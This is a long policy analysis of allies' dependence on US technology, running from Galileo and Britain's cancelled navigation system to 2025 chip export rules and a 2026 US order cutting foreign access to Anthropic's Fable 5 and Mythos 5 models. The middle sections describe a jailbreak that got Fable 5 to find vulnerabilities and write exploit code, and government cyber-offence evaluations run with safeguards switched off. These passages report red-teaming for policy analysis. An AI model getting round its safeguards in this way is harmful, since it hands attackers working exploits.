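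The wish for autonomy best explains why governments continued after 2007, when the commercial case had largely collapsed. Industrial interests better explain how they ran the program. After the EU approved Galileo in 2002, members of the European Space Agency took until May 2003 to agree on their companies' shares of the work. It is hard to imagine so many governments paying for Galileo without work for their companies, but they could have subsidized those companies in other ways. Fear of dependence gave them a reason to choose a navigation system, even though it duplicated GPS.

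If the United States had agreed in 1998 to share control of GPS, Europe might well have settled for a joint system, since the Commission had said one would probably be cheaper. But no American government was likely to give foreigners partial control of a system that guided its weapons.

Critics could reasonably say that Europe paid €10 billion for something it already had. The United States has kept the civilian GPS signal free and has not degraded it since 2000. Europe's EGNOS system, which had cost about €0.7 billion by 2007, could improve the accuracy of GPS to better than 5 meters. Most European countries also had agreements with Washington on using GPS, particularly within NATO, so many of their armed forces regarded PRS, Galileo's encrypted service for governments, as an expensive duplicate. On this view, Europe should have spent the money on applications instead of building Galileo.

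Galileo was poor value as a commercial project, as its critics say, but it was also partly insurance against losing GPS, and the absence of a disaster does not show that the insurance was a waste. London Economics, a consultancy, estimated in a study quoted by the UK government that a sustained loss of satellite navigation would cost Britain alone £1 billion a day. At that rate, a second system could pay for itself within a couple of weeks of an outage. This calculation favours Galileo because it assumes that GPS fails completely while Galileo keeps working, and nobody knows how likely that is.

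Galileo has also brought benefits in ordinary times. Studies during the negotiations estimated that using both systems would improve accuracy by 25 to 40 percent in difficult places such as cities. Competition from Galileo may also have improved GPS. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was "the best investment in GPS" because the American system had improved so much after a period of stagnation. The colleague may have been partly joking, and the Pentagon was already planning to modernize GPS before Europe approved Galileo.

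### Britain studies its own system and cancels it

Britain helped build Galileo and then lost part of its access by leaving the EU. Surrey Satellite Technology had made the navigation payloads for nearly all the satellites in orbit. London-based CGI UK had designed the core of the ground system that controls the satellites and manages the encryption keys, according to GeoConnexion.

The dispute concerned PRS, Galileo's secure signal, since the open signal remained free to everyone. The EU was willing to let Britain use PRS after Brexit but not help develop it, according to Reaction. The EU argued that giving a nonmember access to the secure signal would endanger security. Inside GNSS suggested there were economic reasons as well, since British companies would lose work to European ones. The British government rejected the terms. Europe had made much the same choice in 1999, when it refused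 to rely on GPS because it could use the system but not control it.

In August 2018, after the negotiations failed, the government announced a £92 million study of a British system. Companies and officials spent the next two years designing satellites and antennas. The government may also have hoped that the study would persuade the EU to offer better terms, but the EU did not do so.

The study concluded that a realistic cost would be £5 billion. The University of Sussex's *Academics propose UK alternative to Galileo at just 3% of the cost* put it at about £7 billion, when the country's annual space budget was £370 million. Even the lower figure equalled more than 13 years of that budget. The government postponed the project in March 2020 as concern about the cost grew, and ended it on 30 September. It had spent £64 million, according to *Beam me up, Scotty!* (2020), a blog post citing official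 figures. A new program would look for cheaper and less conventional ways to provide navigation and timing.

Britain had less to gain from a new system than the EU had in 2002. It could still use GPS and Galileo's open signal, which gave it two independent sources of navigation, and it lacked only a secure signal of its own. It would also have had to pay for the whole system alone, whereas more than two dozen EU countries shared the cost of Galileo. The British government spent £64 million studying the risk of denial but judged that removing it was not worth £5 billion.

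## January 2025 to June 2026: the United States restricts allies' access to AI chips and models

In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most of its NATO allies could buy, but it dropped the limits before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it cut every ally off from two leading AI models, a step it had never taken against Europe with GPS.

### The Diffusion rule

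The Biden administration announced the chip limits on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued them as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion rule. The rule mainly targeted China, which could get around earlier controls by buying chips through other countries or renting them in foreign data centers. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule also added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models.

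The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could sell unlimited chips to the 18 allies and partners in the top tier. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists them as Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. About 20 countries, including China and Russia, could not import advanced chips. The remaining 120 or so faced a cap on imports.

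Each capped country could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates to roughly 50,000 H100s. The cap would double if the country's government signed a technology security agreement with Washington. Wójtowicz and Zaręba's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports that orders of up to 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap, and that a company with special certification could buy about 320,000 more outside it. Certified companies had to meet American requirements for data security, staff and suppliers. An ally could therefore get far more than 50,000 chips if it accepted American rules on how its companies secured them.

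The rule also required American companies to keep at least half of their data-center computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even an ally content to rent American computing power could not be sure that much of it would be located on its own soil.

Seventeen EU members fell outside the top tier, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They were the 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO. The top tier also left out five other NATO members, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, so 19 of the 31 American allies in NATO faced the cap. Officially, the top tier was for countries with strong export controls and policies close to Washington's, but Wójtowicz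 and Zaręba found it unclear how officials had applied these criteria.

European officials protested quickly. Two members of the European Commission called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk" (*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). Estonia called the decision "thoughtless and harmful", according to AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market, in a statement published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The EU would probably have struggled to apply a cap in Poland but not in Germany, since the two countries have no customs border between them.

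The cap would not have hurt most of these countries right away. Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its allowance. A full allowance of 50,000 H100s could train a model at California and New York's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But the cap covered a whole country's imports for three years, while the leading American companies kept buying more chips. Wójtowicz and Zaręba expected that private companies in capped countries would eventually be unable to build leading models and might have to import them. The rule would have made a rival program much harder for most of Europe, unless France, Germany or another top-tier country hosted it.

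The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The allies' protests may have contributed to the decision, but the administration also objected to the burden on American companies, and the chipmaker Nvidia had criticized the rule.

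The May announcement only stopped enforcement of the rule. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations months later, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce drafted a replacement that would have required investments from foreign companies, but withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The original rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, when a new chip rule was issued.

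### Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported that the model had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

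This was Anthropic's decision, not the US government's, but it left foreign organizations dependent on an American company's choice of partners. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was widening access, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as an attempt to make amends with European organizations. The company planned to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Britain's AI Security Institute was more closely involved, helping to test the safeguards on Anthropic's next model before its launch.

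The White House published an executive order on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before anyone else saw them. The order kept the threshold for including a model classified. Even a company eager to share a model early with an ally might therefore have to show it to Washington first, under criteria that the ally could not see.

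### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials,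 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Some accounts, including HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), say the 90-minute deadline came with the order, but it seems to have come with the earlier call.

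The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those inside the United States. Under the legal definition it used, a foreign national was anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organization incorporated abroad. A British engineer working in San Francisco lost access along with colleagues in London, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses had built Anthropic's models into their own software, which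 might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

The immediate loss to allies was limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Losing a model they had used for a year would have been far more disruptive.

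### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the public account that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave that weekend. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials called the order a last resort. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

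A phone call that night is the best evidence of what the government wanted. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realized that the letter would force Anthropic to take the models offline and called Lutnick, who told him that this was the goal. If the official is right, the administration wanted to end everyone's access to Fable 5, including Americans', and used a restriction on foreigners because export law let it act quickly. This would also explain why the order made no exception for Britain, whose experts had tested the safeguards.

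In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said this essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which security staff do every day. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

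Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company had an interest in this result, but outside experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Other specialists wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

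Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about this particular technique, but the government had a better argument about jailbreaks that might be found later. The model underneath Fable 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other, and only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would defeat the safeguards across many kinds of task. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level of Mythos, so in the government's view a jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose much more than a jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

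Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Later that month the government also delayed a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which suggests that it was worried about more than one company.

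### Whether using a model is an export

American export law restricts sending goods, software and technology abroad. It also covers *deemed exports*, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. For example, giving a foreign engineer in Texas the plans for a controlled machine can count as sending the plans to the engineer's home country.

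It is much less clear that letting someone use an AI model counts as an export. When a user in Paris types a prompt, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer. The user never sees the weights, which stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model's technology. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Under its rules, deemed exports also do not include object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

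Commerce had taken the same position on cloud computing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department advised that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote use, a bill that would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

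The government could reply that access can transfer some of a model's abilities. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The risk of distillation is a reasonable argument for stopping suspicious bulk use, but a weak one for requiring a license before even one employee in Canada can use the model.

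The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user clearly receives the answer. But the order restricted whole models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help make.

The order relied on two legal provisions. The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. These are odd grounds for cutting off Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about the military intelligence risk, but says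 a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

The Diffusion rule would have created a control category for exports of model weights, but the administration had abandoned the rule a year earlier. Anthropic was not exporting its weights, so the category would not have applied anyway.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. Whether Commerce's reading of the law is correct still matters to allies. If it is, Commerce can cut foreigners off from any model on American servers by sending the developer a letter. If not, Commerce would need a new law or the developer's cooperation.

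### A license requirement that worked as a ban

Many news reports called the order a ban, while lawyers called it a license requirement. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreigners could therefore have legally used the models with the department's permission. But Anthropic had no license when the order took effect, and individual licenses are hardly practical for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the requirement worked as a ban until the government made exceptions.

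Lutnick granted the first exemptions in a second letter on 26 June. They covered "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The French government therefore still could not use Mythos 5, although a French citizen working for one of these partners could.

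| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for selected US organizations |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to selected US organizations; wider access for foreign partners still under discussion |

### How access returned

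Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, told the company that its first changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when users everywhere regained access.

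On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that Anthropic no longer needed a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also said it would give American officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and provide staff and computing power to help test them.

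Allies seem to have had little influence on the result. They called for cooperation on safety standards at the G7 summit in mid-June, but Axios' account of the settlement is mostly about technical fixes and approvals from a series of American agencies. Axios also reported that on 3 July it was still uncertain when Anthropic could release its models to allied countries. Fable 5 was already available again worldwide by then, so the uncertainty presumably concerned Mythos 5.

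Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. It could also limit access without a formal order, as the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed. Mayer Brown describes a second developer, evidently OpenAI, that previewed its new models to the government in June. At the government's request, the company released them first to a small group of partners, whom it identified to the government. It called this a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process for future releases. By mid-July the programmer Willison (2026) was already describing GPT-5.6 Sol as a competitor to Fable 5 in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, so the delay was fairly short.

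### The rules in December 2026

Foreigners no longer need an American license to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, though Anthropic still limits who can use Mythos. The June executive order provides for voluntary review before release. Neither the order nor the withdrawal letter guarantees allies access, and Commerce could send another letter requiring licenses at any time if the courts accept its view of the law.

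The rules for chips are more detailed. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule restricts remote access by controlling the hardware, which puts it on firmer legal ground than the June order because Commerce need not argue that renting out a computer is an export.

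The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Commerce thinks buyers there might divert them. Thailand is a US treaty ally. The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company can equip a data center in Thailand without the license that a Thai competitor would need. This makes it easier for Thailand to rent American computing power than to build its own. Commerce repealed the Diffusion rule in the same document, which finally removed the country caps from the regulations (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

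### How the June order differed from the McMahon Act

The June order lasted 18 days, while Britain waited 12 years after the McMahon Act to regain access to American bomb designs. Much of the difference is because Truman and Eisenhower needed Congress's approval to share weapons secrets, whereas Lutnick could undo the order with another letter. That flexibility also makes access to AI less predictable. Anthropic's foreign customers lost their full access in an evening, while Congress debated the McMahon Act for months before passing it.

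Unlike the McMahon Act, which withheld knowledge, the June order withheld only a finished product. Allies could still buy chips and use Anthropic's older systems, so the order did little to slow any rival program of their own, and it gave their governments a new reason to want one.

The motives also appear to have been different. In 1946 American officials wanted to preserve their monopoly on the bomb and did not think it was in their interest for Britain to have it. In 2026 they were apparently worried that someone would use Fable 5 for cyberattacks, which would endanger Americans as much as anyone else. There is no sign that they meant to stop allies from developing AI, and Trump was criticizing Europe at the time for being too weak in it.

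Neither the 1946 law nor the June order made an exception for close allies. Few members of Congress in 1946 knew about the wartime promises to Britain, and the officials who wrote the June order seem to have been thinking about Anthropic. An ally can lose access because of a dispute in Washington that has nothing to do with it, and good relations with the United States may do little to prevent this.

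The Diffusion rule was closer in purpose to the older denials. Officials wrote it as a lasting policy, ranked allies by trust, and capped the hardware most of them would need to train a frontier model. But Commerce never enforced the caps, so they are poor evidence of how allies would have responded to a real chip shortage.

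## June to December 2026: what allies built, bought and negotiated after losing access

After the June 2026 directive, US allies lobbied for access, joined an American-led supply pact, funded their own AI programs and used Chinese models. Few did only one of these. Most of the programs were under way before 12 June, so the directive, which lasted 18 days, caused less of this activity than the timing suggests. Canada is the main exception, because it made its largest commitments in October and November.

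### Lobbying Washington and Anthropic

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The refusal fits one US official's account that the administration wanted Fable 5 offline for everyone.

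A few days later, allies sought a more general solution at the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), delegates discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to American frontier models. They raised it mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The "certain trusted partners" that Lutnick exempted on 26 June were American organizations.

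The summit was a poor place to press the point. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that the French hosts left out subjects on which the United States would not engage, including broad rules for digital technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a commercial interest in equitable access and appeared to support it, but they did not control the decision.

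Allied leaders also complained in public. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when vital infrastructure depends on one provider. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The EU eventually got some access by negotiating with Anthropic. On 10 September a spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

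The talks took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so they began around April, when Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview. The directive therefore did not prompt them. It may have delayed access, since Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised Mythos 5 three months earlier. But the directive can't explain the whole delay, because ENISA waited another ten weeks after Lutnick withdrew it. By the time ENISA got access, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use.

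Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos by early June, according to Wealth Professional's *Carney launches Canada's AI for All strategy*, while Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview. An ally now needs good relations with a private supplier as well as with Washington, a problem Britain never had with the atomic bomb.

### Pax Silica and Austria's invitation to Anthropic

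On 25 June, with the directive still in force, the European Commission announced that it had signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate export controls against China and supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals. Washington had launched it the previous December with seven signatories, and it had 24 by the end of a summit on 26 June, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined that month, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

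The EU had unveiled a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology three weeks earlier. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called Pax Silica "colonisation". Verfassungsblog criticises the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published assessment of the consequences.

Pax Silica was already six months old, and EU governments were also completing a trade deal with the United States that June, so signing was not a response to the directive. But losing Fable 5 evidently did not worry European governments enough to stop them from signing. They may also have thought they would have more influence as signatories. Dutch and German companies supply machines and optics that American chip production needs, and chips mattered more to Europe's own AI plans than a model that had been public for three days. However, the European Commission's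 *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security, which falls well short of guaranteeing access to American models.

Austria instead suggested bringing the supplier to Europe. Alexander Proell, its state secretary for digitalization, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that they explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). He did not explain how the arrangement would work and admitted that people would doubt whether it was possible.

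They had good reason to, because opening an office in Vienna would not have put Anthropic beyond the reach of American law, and the company would still have trained its models in the United States. Moving the weights to Europe would also have been much more clearly an export than the remote use that Lutnick had restricted. The plan could work only if the US government agreed to it or Anthropic moved its research too. The order ended within days of the letter's publication.

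### What allies were building

Allies had a wide range of programs by the end of the year, from funds for start-ups to a planned frontier model.

| Program | Resources | Target | Latest status | Began before 12 June? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: EUROPA | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Open model with over 400 billion parameters, in 24 languages | Winner chosen 19 June | Yes, February 2026 |
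| EU: AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money; at least €20 billion sought from investors | Up to seven very large data centers | Tender opened 30 July; first sites due about mid-2028 | Yes, February 2025 |
| Britain: Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Support for British developers | Already established by June | Yes |
| Canada: public supercomputer | C$890 million | Shared machine for researchers and companies | Builder to be named early in 2027 | Yes |
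| Canada: stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | More advanced models for businesses and governments | Announced 29 October | No |
| Canada: compute guarantees | Financial backing for 500 megawatts | Compute for Canadian AI companies | Announced in November; details unsettled | No |
| Japan: Noetra | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips; 44 investors | General model around fiscal 2028, robotics model around fiscal 2030 | In development | Probably |
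| South Korea: Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Public support for competing groups of companies | Korean general-purpose models | Four notable Korean models in the first half of 2026 | Yes |

EUROPA looks most like a rival program, but the contest behind it began before the directive. The Commission opened the contest on 13 February and applications closed on 13 April, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The Commission chose the winning consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, one week after the directive. The contest rules called for a model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

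The computing allowance, 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity, seems too small for that. A training run at the American states' legal threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, would need about 8,000 H100s running for a year. EuroHPC would need the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s for the allowance to provide that much, which is probably far more than its scientific supercomputers have. Domyn may find more compute elsewhere, and a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, would reduce the computation needed for training.

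The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) links 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to the world's most advanced systems. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has seven times as many, although size is only a rough guide to ability. EUROPA could still be useful to European governments that want a model they can inspect and run themselves, especially in languages American companies neglect. In late July, Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) still described the model as something the consortium would build.

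The EU's gigafactories would add much more computing power, but slowly. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the EU's public commitment has shrunk since it announced the plan in 2025, and governments are still competing over where to put the data centers and whose companies should lead. The earlier joint European projects ELDO and Galileo had the same problems.

Britain's £500 million fund supports companies and is not paying for a government model. Private investors are separately putting together £1 billion for AI infrastructure. Both efforts were under way before the cutoff, though it plausibly gave them a powerful new justification, as The Next Web argued.

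Canada has the program most likely to have grown because of the directive. On 29 October Carney promised to buy a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that makes AI for businesses and governments. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages and check whether Cohere is meeting its commitments. It must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030.

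In the November budget, the government also promised to help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of computing capacity. Canada now has only about 300 megawatts of AI data centers, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). An H100 chip needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 500 megawatts could run about 350,000 of them.

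The plan addresses a problem that small companies have even when nobody denies them technology. A data center developer needs large, reliable customers before it can borrow money to build, so it prefers an established foreign company to a Canadian start-up that might fail. The government would apparently group the start-ups and guarantee their purchases, so a developer could treat them as one safe customer.

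Canada was already investing in computing and AI. In 2024 it promised C$2 billion for computing and, that December, C$240 million to Cohere. It opened applications to build the supercomputer on 15 April 2026 and published a new AI strategy on 4 June. The strategy included C$700 million to subsidize computing costs, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026).

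The evidence from timing is therefore mixed. The October investment was nearly seven times larger than the earlier promise to Cohere, and the cutoff probably helped Carney justify it. But Canada was also in a trade war with the United States, and Carney had warned in January about countries having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant cloud companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* treats both the trade war and the cutoff as reasons for the policy.

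Japan and South Korea have been more selective about what they build. Noetra, which a Japanese government agency selected, is developing models for robots, factories, transport and health care, where Japanese companies have useful data and experience. Its 44 investors include MUFG Bank, and companies including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are taking part in the research. The planning probably began before the directive, because so many organizations are unlikely to have come together in the three months between the directive and Brookings' account of the project.

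South Korea has domestic groups compete for government support. Epoch AI, a research organization, added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The South Korean science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings finds this impressive for the money spent, but says Korean models are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

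Most of these programs would not survive a serious American denial of chips. Noetra plans to use Nvidia chips, and Nvidia is an investor in Cohere. Mistral, the leading French AI company, increasingly relies on Nvidia hardware and on financing and customers from Microsoft. The programs protect allies reasonably well against a repeat of the June order, which did not restrict chip sales, but much less against chip restrictions like the Diffusion rule.

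### Chinese models as another supplier

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. An ally that wanted to run the model itself would need about 35 H100s just to hold the weights in memory at one byte per parameter.

Woodward and Rogoyski summarize a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability that British and American government testers published on 23 July. In one set of 41 tasks, each model had to exploit recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In another test, the models tried to work their way through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert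 about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model the testers had seen on the V8 tasks, scoring 32 percent overall against the previous leader's 24 percent. But it was far behind the closed models at the hardest part. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than these figures suggest. Kimi K3's overall score is also quite uncertain because it came from a single set of tasks.

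This gap may matter little to an ally that mainly wants to write software or process documents. It matters much more to an agency such as ENISA, which wants to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. Kimi K3 is a decent substitute for Fable 5 in ordinary work but a poor one for Mythos 5 in cyberdefense. Allies can download it to protect themselves against American denial, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it also gives criminals a capable tool.

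European use of Chinese models was growing anyway. Brookings thinks their low price weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, which may be a bigger obstacle to EUROPA than any US action. A government can keep an open-weight model as a backup even if it normally uses an American one.

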